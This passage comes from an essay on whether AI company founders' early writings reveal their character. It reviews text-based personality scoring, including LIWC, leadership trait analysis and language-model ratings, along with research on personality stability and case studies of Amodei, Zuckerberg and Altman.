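The standard way to measure these traits is a questionnaire. People rate statements such as "I am someone who is talkative" from 1 to 5, and the researcher adds up the answers, reversing the scores for statements that describe the opposite of the trait. Van Mil and colleagues used 44 questions, but several studies of language models used only ten, or two per trait. Short questionnaires are noisy, so some of the disagreement between software and questionnaire scores comes from error in the questionnaire.

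The Big Five describe temperament better than character. None of the five traits is honesty, so some psychologists prefer HEXACO, a six-trait model that adds honesty–humility. Even a perfectly accurate Big Five profile of a founder would not establish whether he keeps his promises.

### Counting words

The oldest of the common methods uses Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues developed. Its dictionary assigns words to categories such as negative emotion or first-person pronouns. The program counts the words in each category and divides by the length of the text. To turn the percentages into a trait score, a researcher multiplies each one by a weight from an earlier study and adds the results:

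trait score = weight₁ × category₁ + weight₂ × category₂ + …

Altman's 2020 post about being misunderstood has 308 words including its footnote, and seven of them (2.3%) are "I" or "me". Three of those seven are in the footnote, where Altman quotes Coco Chanel. Without the footnote, the count is four out of 286 words, or 1.4%. A researcher who forgot to remove the quotation would attribute Chanel's use of "I" and "me" to Altman.

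Van Mil and colleagues had the same problem with software developers' comments on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. Developers type an exclamation mark to insert an image, and one scoring formula counts exclamation marks as a sign of high conscientiousness and high neuroticism. Removing blocks of code cut the error by up to 36%. Word counts also miss tone, so a program would have scored Jane Austen's joke about disliking Walter Scott as real dislike.

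The best summary of LIWC's accuracy is *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022), a meta-analysis that pooled 31 samples with 85,724 people. It compared 52 word categories with people's ratings of their own personalities and with observers' ratings of them. For self-ratings, the strongest correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.14 depending on the trait, and the 52 categories together explained 5.1% of the differences between people. For observers' ratings, the strongest correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.39, and the categories together explained 38.5%.

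Since the variance explained is the square of a correlation, those totals correspond to correlations of about 0.23 for self-ratings and 0.62 for observers' ratings. One explanation for the gap is that observers judge people by the same words the software scores. Someone who uses a lot of angry words will probably seem hostile to a reader, whether or not he is hostile at home. Self-ratings are imperfect too, because people flatter themselves and a friend may notice what they miss. But most readers know a founder only through his words and his reputation. If their impression of him matches the software's score, the match may show only that both are based on the same words.

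### Leadership Trait Analysis

Margaret Hermann, an American political scientist, developed Leadership Trait Analysis to study heads of government, who rarely agree to take personality tests. She set out the method in a 1999 guide, *Assessing Leadership Style*. A coder, or nowadays usually a program, gives the leader seven scores:

| Trait | What the coder examines | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
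| Belief in one's ability to control events | Verbs | The speaker or his group takes responsibility for planning or starting something |
| Need for power | Verbs | The action is meant to gain, keep or restore power |
| Self-confidence | "I", "me", "my", "mine", "myself" | The speaker appears as the instigator, an authority or someone receiving praise |
| Conceptual complexity | Words that signal nuance or certainty | Words such as "possibly" outnumber words such as "absolutely" |
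| Task focus | Words about getting work done or about people's feelings | Words such as "plan" outnumber words such as "appreciation" |
| Distrust of others | Mentions of people outside the speaker's group | The speaker expresses doubt or suspicion about them |
| In-group bias | Mentions of the speaker's own group | The speaker praises it, stresses its strength or defends its identity |

Each score is a share of the relevant words, not of all the words in the text. Suppose that a founder's interview answers contain 40 words that bear on conceptual complexity, 26 of which signal nuance and 14 certainty. His score is

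26 ÷ (26 + 14) = 0.65

The score means little until the researcher compares it with other people's. If other founders average 0.55 in similar interviews, with a standard deviation of 0.08, this founder's 0.65 is 1.25 standard deviations above average. But 40 words are a small sample. If each word were an independent draw from his usual speech, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.15 either way, so his usual score could be anywhere from 0.50, which is below average, to 0.80. With 400 such words, the margin would shrink to about 0.05. Hermann therefore asked for at least 50 interview answers of 100 words or more, from different times and on different subjects.

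She preferred interviews to speeches because speechwriters often write the speeches and plan them for effect. A leader answering a reporter has less time to polish his words and less control over the subject. Founders' essays are closer to speeches. Altman had 16 people review *How To Be Successful*, whereas he had to answer on the spot in his public conversation with Tyler Cowen. But experienced speakers rehearse answers to familiar questions, and the interviewer's choice of topics also affects the words they use.

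Hermann's traits bear more directly on oversight than the Big Five do. She argued that leaders who score high on both need for power and belief in their ability to control events tend to challenge the constraints on them, while leaders who score low on both tend to work within them. Applying this to founders would require new comparison data, since her comparison groups are political leaders. Advice about starting companies naturally contains many verbs about planning and starting things, so almost any founder who writes it could score high on belief in control when compared with politicians.

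### Models trained on people who took a test

A second approach uses a program to find the weights. Researchers give volunteers a personality questionnaire, collect things they have written or said, and convert each text into numbers. These may be word frequencies or embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. The program then looks for the weights that best reproduce the questionnaire scores from these numbers, and the researchers test those weights on people whose data the program did not use.

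A model of this kind learns how word use relates to personality among the people who wrote its training texts. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes one widely used collection of 2,467 stream-of-consciousness essays with a median length of 726 words. Other collections contain Facebook updates and Reddit posts. None of these texts closely resembles an email to Elon Musk about who should control a laboratory.

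Van Mil and colleagues tested how accurately such tools score a new kind of text. They scored GitHub comments with a formula derived from blogs, another derived from tweets, and Personality Insights, a commercial tool that IBM has since withdrawn. They then compared the results with questionnaires that 267 developers filled in. They reported an average error rate of 41%, meaning that 95% of errors fell within about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged across the five traits and three tools. The typical error was smaller, but a developer whom a tool scored at 0.5 could still plausibly have a questionnaire score anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The researchers warned against using the scores for decisions about individuals, though they thought group averages could be useful.

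Newer models do better when researchers train them on the same kind of text that they will score. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 American adults, who spoke about 3,000 words each on average and rated themselves on a ten-question personality test. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, its scores correlated with self-ratings at 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. The correlation for neuroticism was about 0.4 in both runs. For extraversion it was 0.39 in one run and 0.17 in the other, and for openness it was slightly below zero.

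A correlation of 0.72 is very high for this field, but it may not hold for other people. The test group had only about 104 members, and the interviews came from five earlier studies of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, injured people, students and other adults. These groups talked about different things. If they also differed in average conscientiousness, part of the correlation could come from language that shows which group a person belonged to, such as firefighters. Nobody has a comparable set of founders' texts and test scores for training a model.

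### Asking a language model

The easiest method is to give a large language model a text and ask for the author's traits. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani told the model to act as a social psychologist and score each Big Five trait from −0.5 to +0.5. In some runs they also asked how confident it was. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that their correlations with self-ratings were about 0.25 to 0.40, but Di Cursi and colleagues put the best of them between 0.25 and 0.29. Both report that the model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Peters and Matz found correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 in a related study using Facebook posts.

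Interviews produced lower correlations. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, prompted three models with the interviews that Zhu's group later used for fine-tuning, and found no correlation above 0.27. In the 2026 study, GPT-5 mini did worse without extra training, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.16. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports that models without task-specific training performed worst.

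The models were much more consistent than accurate. When Zhu, Jin and Coifman ran the same interviews through a model three times, the trait scores hardly changed. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italian users to models from Google and OpenAI. The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.58 to 0.83, depending on the trait, but their combined scores correlated with the users' own ratings at only 0.18 to 0.31. If three chatbots give a journalist the same answer about a founder, their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, because the models may have learned the same stereotypes about how an anxious or ambitious person writes.

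The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Di Cursi and colleagues asked GPT-4 and four smaller models whether a trait was present or absent in a text. When they added detailed descriptions of the trait, the models gave fewer invalid answers but were more likely to label the trait present. They concluded that no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. A critic who gives a model a full description of a grandiose personality and asks whether a blog post fits it could get a yes because of the description.

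The most favorable results come from people speaking freely about their own lives. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) used seven commercial models to score recordings of people's passing thoughts and daily video diaries. Averaging the models' scores gave the strongest agreement with self-ratings. The researchers described this agreement as comparable to or better than the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by others who know the person. The scores also predicted daily behavior and mental health.

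The University of Michigan press release *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* states that the models' ratings often matched people's self-ratings better than ratings by friends or family did. This comparison relied on typical figures from other research. The release states further down that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The results are encouraging, but the study covered only a little more than 160 people.

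*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports that models' scores for psychiatric symptoms, based on short spoken diaries, correlated with self-reports at 0.42 on average. It compares this with 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person. This is only indirect evidence about founders' writings, because symptoms are not personality traits and people recording a diary for researchers have usually agreed to talk about how they feel, while a founder writing about pricing or hiring has not.

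People who know the author can still judge personality better than a language model can. In a 2024 experiment by Derner and colleagues, described by Di Cursi and colleagues, 155 Czech participants each wrote four short letters, such as a complaint and an apology. Both the participants' partners and outside raters judged their personalities more accurately than GPT-4 did. Newer models may infer more from the same letters, but no model can detect a trait that the letters don't reflect.

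### What a correlation means for one founder

Many of the better results for untrained language models are near 0.3, so it is worth working out what that figure allows anyone to conclude about a single author. Assume that scores and traits both follow a normal distribution, and measure each in standard deviations from the average. If a founder's writing scores 2, which is higher than about 98% of people, then

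expected trait = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6

The expected trait is much closer to the average than the score, because most extreme scores owe a lot to chance. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95

and the 95% range is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.95, or from about −1.3 to +2.5. The founder could be well below average on the trait or extremely high on it. The chance that he is below average is about 26%, and the chance that he really is at 2 or above is only about 7%.

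The same calculation for other results in the research gives the following figures, again for an author who scores 2:

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Expected trait | 95% range | Chance that the author is below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | Strongest single word category against self-ratings | 0.3 | −1.7 to +2.2 | 39% |
| 0.30 | Language models reading Facebook posts | 0.6 | −1.3 to +2.5 | 26% |
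| 0.42 | Language models scoring diaries for symptoms | 0.8 | −0.9 to +2.6 | 18% |
| 0.72 | Best fine-tuned result, for conscientiousness | 1.4 | +0.1 to +2.8 | 2% |

A very high score would be strong evidence about one person if scores correlated with the trait at 0.72, but at 0.3 it is weak evidence. If a high trait means being in the top fifth of the population, then at 0.3 an author whose score is in the top fifth has about a 33% chance of having the high trait, compared with 20% for someone picked at random. The likelihood ratio is about 2, slightly higher than the 1.5 assumed for the invented boastful essay.

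A correlation of 0.3 is much more useful for comparing large groups than for comparing two people. Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 authors and compares the 1,000 highest with the 1,000 lowest. The high scorers will average about 1.05 standard deviations higher on the actual trait, with a margin of error of only about 0.08, because the individual errors mostly cancel out. But if the researcher picks two of the 10,000 authors at random and guesses that the one with the higher score has more of the trait, the guess will be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

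### Executives and founders

Studies of business leaders mostly compare groups. Researchers have trouble finding leaders who will take a personality test, so Theil, Hovy and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Top-Down Influence?*, used votes from the Personality Database, a website where visitors vote on the personalities of celebrities. Visitors vote using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or distinctions, such as extravert or introvert. Psychologists have found little evidence that people fall into such types, so the researchers used the share of votes for each side of a distinction instead of a single type. They trained models to predict these shares from what 32 chief executives, including Musk, said on calls with financial analysts.

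Their best model's predictions correlated with the votes at 0.70 for extraversion against introversion, 0.45 for sensing against intuition, 0.40 for judging against perceiving, and almost zero for thinking against feeling. These figures measure how well the model predicted the crowd's opinion of the executives, not the executives' personalities. Most voters have presumably never met Mark Zuckerberg, whom they consider an introvert, and know him from news coverage and interviews. The test also used only 84 calls, which came from just a few people because the researchers kept each executive's calls together. A model that happened to rank those few people correctly would get a high correlation.

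Two larger studies inferred founders' Big Five traits from Twitter and looked at how their companies fared. In *Founder Personality and Entrepreneurial Outcomes*, Freiberg and Matz studied 10,541 pairs of founders and start-ups and found that the inferred traits were associated with milestones such as raising venture capital. Columbia Business School went further in an announcement, claiming that it is possible to determine whether a start-up will succeed and that this "comes down to the founder's personality traits". An association across the whole sample does not justify that claim about any one founder.

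The other study covered more than 21,000 companies. According to UNSW's *Founder personality could predict start-up success* (2023), the algorithm could distinguish successful founders "with 82.5 per cent accuracy". The researchers counted a company as successful if it had been acquired, had acquired another company, or had listed on a stock exchange. The accuracy figure is hard to judge without knowing whom the successful founders were compared with, such as ordinary employees or founders who failed, and what share of the test group was successful. If 80% of the founders in a test had failed, a program that predicted failure for everyone would be 80% accurate.

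Success may also change how founders tweet. A founder whose company has just gone public has reasons to sound calm and outgoing, and may have staff helping with the tweets. Using only tweets from before the outcome can reduce this problem. Even then, buying or selling a company doesn't show whether a founder is honest or accepts oversight. Bankman-Fried's FTX bought other companies before it collapsed, so he would have counted as a success under a definition that includes acquisitions.

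### Why founders are harder to score than volunteers

Editing distorts automated scores more than it distorts a human reader's judgment, because LIWC counts small words, such as pronouns and hedges, that are among the first things a good editor changes. An essay that several people helped write also mixes their habits with the founder's. Emails mostly avoid these problems, but their scores depend on the recipient. A program would probably score Brockman as more agreeable in his New Year's message to Musk than in his journal.

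Few founders left enough text from their youth to score. Zhu, Jin and Coifman found that when a model was given about 100 tokens (fewer than 100 words), most correlations fell below 0.06. Results were best at about 1,000 tokens. Van Mil and colleagues found that estimates were unreliable below 100 words and improved little beyond about 1,200. At roughly 90 words, Altman's post about founders and religion is too short to score.

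A longer text from a single week isn't enough either. In the Facebook study, Marengo and colleagues compared scores from two consecutive years of the same people's posts and found correlations of only 0.44 to 0.60. If scores from a whole year of posts vary this much, one angry article that Amodei wrote before the Iraq war can reveal little about his usual temperament even in 2003, let alone whether it lasted. The public parts of Brockman's journal are longer, but lawyers chose them because they were damaging or helpful, so scoring them would partly measure the lawyers' choices.

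Founders are also more alike than the public in some respects, which lowers the correlation. If a program's scores correlate at 0.3 with boldness in the general population, and boldness varies half as much among founders, the correlation among founders falls to about 0.16 by the standard formula for a restricted range.

Language models are also harder to rely on here because their training data includes writing about these founders. The volunteers in the interview studies were anonymous, so a model could rate them only on their words. A model that rates Altman's old essays may also draw on thousands of articles about his dismissal in 2023 without mentioning them. If it rates him as evasive from his 2013 blog posts, it may be repeating what critics wrote ten years later, and its rating could be mistaken for independent support for those critics.

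Removing the name and asking the model whether it recognizes a passage may not be enough, because a resemblance to a founder's known writing can still affect the rating even if the model doesn't report it. A stronger check is to give the model the same unfamiliar paragraph several times, attributed to Altman, to Amodei and to an unknown student, and see whether the ratings change. If the paragraph is rated more manipulative under one name than another, the difference can't come from the writing. The same check would work on human raters, who have also read about these founders.

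## Whether the writer's character lasts

Even an accurate personality score would describe a founder only as he was when he wrote the text. Amodei was about 20 when he published his student article, Zuckerberg was 19 when he sent his best-known messages, and Thiel was about 27 when his book on Stanford appeared. To judge them today by those texts, a reader needs to know how much people change after their teens and twenties, and whether people of any age behave consistently enough for a text to reveal what they will do in other situations.

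### How much people change

Psychologists measure the stability of personality in two ways. Rank-order stability is how closely people keep their position relative to others on a trait. Researchers measure it by testing the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. Average change is how much the group's average score changes between the tests. If everyone in a class became calmer by the same amount, the rank-order correlation would be 1, even though everyone was less anxious than before.

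A student who is ruder than his classmates at 20 can be polite at 45 and still be ruder than they are. The rank-order figures are needed to compare two founders of the same age, but judging whether a founder is now steady enough for his job also means allowing for average change, which is an improvement for most people.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) pooled 3,217 correlations between people's earlier and later trait scores, from 152 long-term studies. Over a gap of 6.7 years, the average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, and it leveled off at about 0.74 between 50 and 70. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn and colleagues, 2022) updated this work with newer studies of 178,503 people. It also found that stability rises through early life, but with little further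 increase after 25. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) found instead that stability rises until midlife and falls in old age. On either account, something a founder wrote at 19 is a poorer guide to his later personality than something he wrote at 30.

Bleidorn and colleagues also found that unhealthy traits were less stable than healthy ones, and narrow traits less stable than broad ones. Critics of founders mostly look for traits such as arrogance or callousness, which are the kind less likely to last.

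*Do students' personality traits change during medical training* found that medical students changed both relative to one another and as a group. Their trait scores in the first and sixth years correlated at 0.56 on average. The correlation was lowest for agreeableness, at 0.50, and average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations. Average conscientiousness fell by 0.25 standard deviations, although people usually become more conscientious with age.

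Very few studies follow people for decades. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compares how 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school in 1960 with how they answered the same kind of questions 50 years later. The average rank-order correlation was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Traits changed by half a standard deviation on average, mostly toward maturity.

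*Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) compared teachers' ratings of Scottish 14-year-olds with ratings of 174 of them at 77 and found no significant stability in the six characteristics rated. Damian and colleagues suggest that the change of rater may explain this, since the later ratings came from the participants themselves or close acquaintances. Biographers also change raters when they compare a founder's own blog with his colleagues' recollections, so a mismatch between the two may not mean that the founder changed.

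| Age at first test | Gap | Rank-order correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| College years | 6.7 years | 0.54 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| Medical students | about 6 years | 0.56 | *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training* |
| 30 | 6.7 years | 0.64 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| 50 to 70 | 6.7 years | 0.74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| 16 | 50 years | 0.23 | Damian and colleagues |

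If traits follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.54 means that about 46% of the students in the top fifth on a trait will still be there seven years later, compared with 20% by chance. With a correlation of 0.23, about 30% will.

More than 20 years have passed since Amodei's article, so the correlation for someone his age probably lies between those two figures, at perhaps 0.4. The error in reading a trait from a text comes on top of that. If a text score correlates with the trait at 0.3, as in many of the studies of language models, and the old text bears on today's trait only through the trait he had then, the correlation between the text score and the trait today is

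0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

A student whose writing puts him in the top fifth would have about a 25% chance of being in the top fifth now, compared with 20% for anyone else.

### One essay and a hundred essays

In all these studies, people filled out questionnaires about how they generally behave. Researchers also disagree about whether people behave consistently enough to be called "honest" or "bold" at all.

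In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at home and in games. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed this and other research and concluded that such correlations rarely exceed about 0.3. He thought psychologists had overestimated how much broad traits shape behavior and underestimated the effect of situations.

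In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued from these findings that most people lack general virtues such as honesty or compassion and have narrow, local traits instead. People with general virtues would show them across very different situations, he reasoned, and the experiments suggest that most people don't. In one of his examples, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Hartshorne and May's results also fit the idea of local traits, since children who copied from an answer key on one test were very likely to do so on a similar test months later.

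Doris's critics reply that situations don't fully determine behavior either. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated in 1983 that the effects in several famous situational experiments, including Darley and Batson's, were equivalent to correlations of about 0.4, only moderately larger than the maximum Mischel gave for traits. A low average correlation for traits also doesn't rule out a minority of people who are honest almost everywhere.

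William Fleeson offered a different reply in 2001. He had students report several times a day, for about two weeks, how they were behaving at that moment. Each student's behavior varied widely, so the same person could be outgoing at lunch and withdrawn by evening. But when Fleeson split each student's reports into two halves and averaged each half, the two averages correlated at about 0.9 across students. A person's average behavior is therefore very stable, even though their behavior at any one moment is hard to predict.

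A standard formula connects Mischel's low correlations with Fleeson's high ones. If single acts correlate at *r*, the averages of two sets of *n* acts correlate at

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

and the average of *n* acts correlates with one new act at

*r*√*n* ÷ √(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Using Hartshorne and May's 0.23 for *r*, and treating each essay as an act in a different situation, gives these figures:

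| Essays read | Correlation with another set of the same size | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.47 |

Mischel, Doris and Fleeson would all expect little from a single essay, but they would disagree about a hundred essays. Fleeson's results imply that a hundred would give a reliable picture of how the writer usually behaves, provided they came from a wide range of situations. Doris could answer that a hundred posts on the same blog are one situation repeated, so they only show how the writer behaves when blogging. This objection is a good one for founders, because hardly anything they wrote when young involved the temptations they face now. A decision about whether to release a dangerous model is also a single act, and an average is a mediocre guide to a single act. Even on the most favorable assumptions, the last column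 can never rise above 0.48, however many essays someone reads.

Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that the lasting part of a personality is often an if–then pattern. One child becomes aggressive when adults warn him but not when other children tease him, while another does the reverse. A biographer applying this idea to a founder has to find early texts from situations that resemble the founder's present one.

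### What power does to people

The people in the long-term studies mostly led ordinary lives, whereas the founders acquired enormous wealth and authority after their early writings. If power changes people, the stability figures are too high for the founders.

Some of the best-known evidence that power changes people has not held up. In a 2006 article, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked one group to recall having power over somebody and another to recall somebody having power over them, then asked everyone to draw a letter E on their own forehead. A third of the first group drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the second. When the Many Labs 3 project repeated another experiment from that article in 2016, with far more participants, it found practically no effect of power on taking other people's perspective. In 2010 Dana Carney,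 Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported from an experiment with 42 people that standing in a "power pose" changed hormone levels and increased risk-taking. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues tried it with 200 people and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but affected neither their hormone levels nor their risk-taking.

Experiments that give people real control over money are more convincing than ones that ask them to remember having power or to strike a pose. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some participants decide how to split payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options took more for themselves at the group's expense. Those who had scored as honest beforehand behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. Other research suggests that power brings out traits people already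 have. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that it made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their self-image, and less selfish if it mattered a lot.

If power only reveals character, a founder's early texts should become more informative once he gains power. Bendahan's results suggest that even a good early record offers limited reassurance. His participants played for modest sums in a laboratory, so the size of the effect on someone who runs a company for 20 years is unknown.

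### Amodei's article and his later campaigns

In his March 2003 article, Amodei demanded that students end their passivity over Iraq "right now and without delay". Two days later he helped lead a campus walkout, which Iofinova and Srinivasan covered in the next issue of the same newspaper. The organizers had been planning it since the previous Wednesday, so his urgency was probably meant to get people to come.

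The walkout strengthens the article as evidence, because Amodei gave his own time to the cause he was scolding others for neglecting. It also makes him seem less impatient, because the organizers welcomed two pro-war groups that set up their own tables. Members of one group said the organizers had treated them with respect, though they would have liked to hear about the event earlier. Amodei told the reporters that scientists are "not in some ivory tower". Merely opposing the war was common at Caltech, where students had collected nearly a thousand signatures against it, The California Tech reported on April 7.

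Twenty-two years later he was again arguing in public that people were failing to take something seriously. Big Technology wrote that he had spent 2025 "at war" over AI, and Fortune (2025) called one of his interviews emotionally charged. In February 2026 he said he could not "in good conscience" give in to the Pentagon's demands over military uses of AI, according to Fortune. He was risking much more than he had in 2003. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the Pentagon had given Anthropic three days to accept its terms or face measures such as being labeled a supply-chain risk.

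People who knew him in between describe something similar. Big Technology's profile reports that at Princeton he had strong views about how things should be and didn't fit a system that rewarded individual achievement. At OpenAI he wrote long memos about values, which some colleagues found inspiring and others heavy-handed. But he made these arguments inside institutions, and the profile mentions no public campaign between the walkout and his time at Anthropic.

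His readiness to campaign on moral questions seems to have lasted, or at least to have returned when he had a cause and an audience. This is a local trait in Doris's sense, one tied to a particular kind of situation, since in both cases he argues publicly about a danger he thinks others are ignoring. His motives may differ between the two cases, because a student gains little by opposing a war and the head of an AI company can profit from restrictions on competitors. The article also doesn't show how he behaves when someone with authority over him tells him he is wrong.

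### Zuckerberg's messages and Facebook's record

In early 2004, soon after launching Facebook from his Harvard dormitory, Zuckerberg offered a friend information about anyone at the university. He wrote that he had more than 4,000 emails, pictures and addresses, that people had "just submitted it", and that they were "dumb fucks" for trusting him. Business Insider published the exchange in 2010. Later that year Zuckerberg told Jose Antonio Vargas of the *New Yorker* that he "absolutely" regretted such messages, and added, "I think I've grown and learned a lot."

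The founder's claim at 26 that he had matured since he was 19 was reasonable, since most people do mature between those ages. But his manners could have improved without any change in his attitude to other people's data. Each needs to be judged on different evidence, and there is a long public record on his attitude to data.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in 2011 that Facebook had changed its site in 2009, before the interview, so that information users had set as private became public. Facebook settled by promising not to deceive users about privacy. In 2015 it learned that a quiz app had passed data on its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but it didn't notify the people affected until 2018, when it put their number at up to 87 million. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had broken its earlier promise. The FTC also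 said the company had targeted advertising using phone numbers that people had supplied for account security.

The 2004 messages, which suggested that Zuckerberg would be careless with users' trust, were a better guide to his later conduct than the 2010 statement. He can't easily blame subordinates, because he controls a majority of the votes. Still, the record doesn't prove a lasting contempt for users, because all companies that depend on targeted advertising have a reason to collect and use more data than people expect. Google, for example, paid the FTC $22.5 million in 2012 for misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. A more respectful founder in the same business might have had a cleaner record, though probably not a spotless one. The messages alone could have been a teenager showing off, but they are worth remembering because of his later conduct.

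### Would Altman's early writing have shown that he avoids conflict?

In an April 2026 post, Altman called himself "conflict-averse" and apologized for handling himself badly in a conflict with OpenAI's previous board. He also said he was proud of having "held the line" against Musk's demand for control. So by his own account he avoids some conflicts and not others, which is the sort of if–then pattern that Mischel and Shoda described. He may put off unpleasant conversations with colleagues but fight hard when someone threatens his position.

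His early blog would hardly have revealed a tendency to avoid conflict. People avoid conflict by not sending a message or not raising a subject, and an essay about start-ups would not show those omissions. Giving advice to strangers also carries little risk of a quarrel with any particular person. The nearest thing to a hint is his 2019 remark that he used to hate and avoid criticism, but he presented this as a habit he had outgrown.

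Altman's emails to Musk are better evidence, because Musk was forceful and Altman needed his support. When Musk gave his ultimatum in September 2017, Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Someone who dislikes confrontation might well write that, but so might anyone whose largest donor had just threatened to stop giving. Knowing the 2026 description makes the email look more revealing than it would have in 2017.

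Altman's description of himself as conflict-averse calls for some caution. He wrote the post while preparing for the Musk trial, where his honesty was likely to come up, and "conflict-averse" is a kinder term than "dishonest" for someone who tells people what they want to hear. Someone who only dreads confrontation should be willing to correct a false impression in writing, or once tempers have cooled, even when doing so hurts his interests. If he lets it stand when it benefits him and no confrontation is likely, fear of conflict is a poor explanation.

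### How security clearances treat old conduct

The US government regularly has to decide how much someone's youthful conduct should count against them when they seek access to secrets. Under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), officials are supposed to consider the "whole person", meaning all reliable information, past and present, favorable and unfavorable. For each piece of conduct, they look at how serious it was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age and maturity, whether the person acted voluntarily and why, whether the person has changed, whether anyone could use it to pressure them, and how likely it is to happen again.

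The guidelines give no points or fixed time limits. An old offense can stop counting if it was minor, rare or long enough ago that it is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on the person's present reliability. A recent or recurring pattern can disqualify someone even when no single incident would. Applied to two of the founders' texts, the most relevant factors come out like this:

| Factor | Zuckerberg's messages | Amodei's article |
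|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | An offer to share people's private data | No misconduct; favorable evidence of public spirit |
| Frequency and recency | Almost 23 years ago, but months earlier he had copied students' photos without permission for another website | Almost 24 years ago, in the same week as the walkout |
| Age | 19 | 19 or 20 |
| Motive | Probably showing off to a friend | Probably getting people to the walkout |
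| Change since | Said in 2010 that he regretted the messages | Now has a commercial interest in some of his causes |
| Likelihood of recurrence | Higher because of Facebook's privacy record after 2010 | Higher because of his campaigns since 2025 |

The messages would probably count for little if Facebook had behaved well after 2010. Likewise, Amodei can claim little credit for a good deed at 20 unless his later conduct resembles it.

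Officials who decide on security clearances care a great deal about whether applicants are truthful about their past. In one 2026 case at DOHA, the Defense Department's office for clearance hearings, an applicant admitted using LSD twice in college in 2020. The judge agreed with a psychologist that this raised no present concern about the applicant's judgement, but separately considered the allegation that he had lied about drugs on a government form in 2022. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00531*, Harvey (2026) decided that another applicant had overcome the concerns about drugs and computer misuse but not those about personal conduct, a heading that covers dishonesty and rule-breaking, and denied the clearance.

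A founder's reaction when an old text comes out is more recent evidence of his character than the text itself. Zuckerberg acknowledged his messages and said he regretted them, which counts in his favor. A founder who falsely denied writing something would give a board a better reason to distrust him than most of what people write at 19.

Unlike readers of old blogs, officials can question the applicant, require him to fill in forms and penalize him for lying on them. They also resolve any doubt against him, because he has no right to see secrets and the government can usually find someone else for the job. A reader who applied that rule along with the nine factors would reject nearly every founder, since some doubt always remains about a person known mainly from his early writing.

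## What early forecasts and policy positions show about judgement

A founder's record of forecasts is direct evidence of judgement, because anyone can check a dated prediction once the date has passed. Readers have no such test for whether a young blogger was arrogant or anxious, so they can go on disagreeing about it indefinitely. Forecasts show only part of a founder's judgement, though, since people with accurate beliefs can still make bad decisions.

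In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant, according to Harford (2026) in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* He spent two decades collecting dated forecasts from experts on politics and economics. On average, the experts did little better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

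### How to score a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, (probability − outcome)², which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. A single forecast scores between 0, which is perfect, and 1. Suppose a founder gives a 90% chance that his company will release a product this year and a 70% chance that a rival will go bankrupt. The product comes out, but the rival survives:

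(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

(0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The average is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% both times would have scored 0.25 too.

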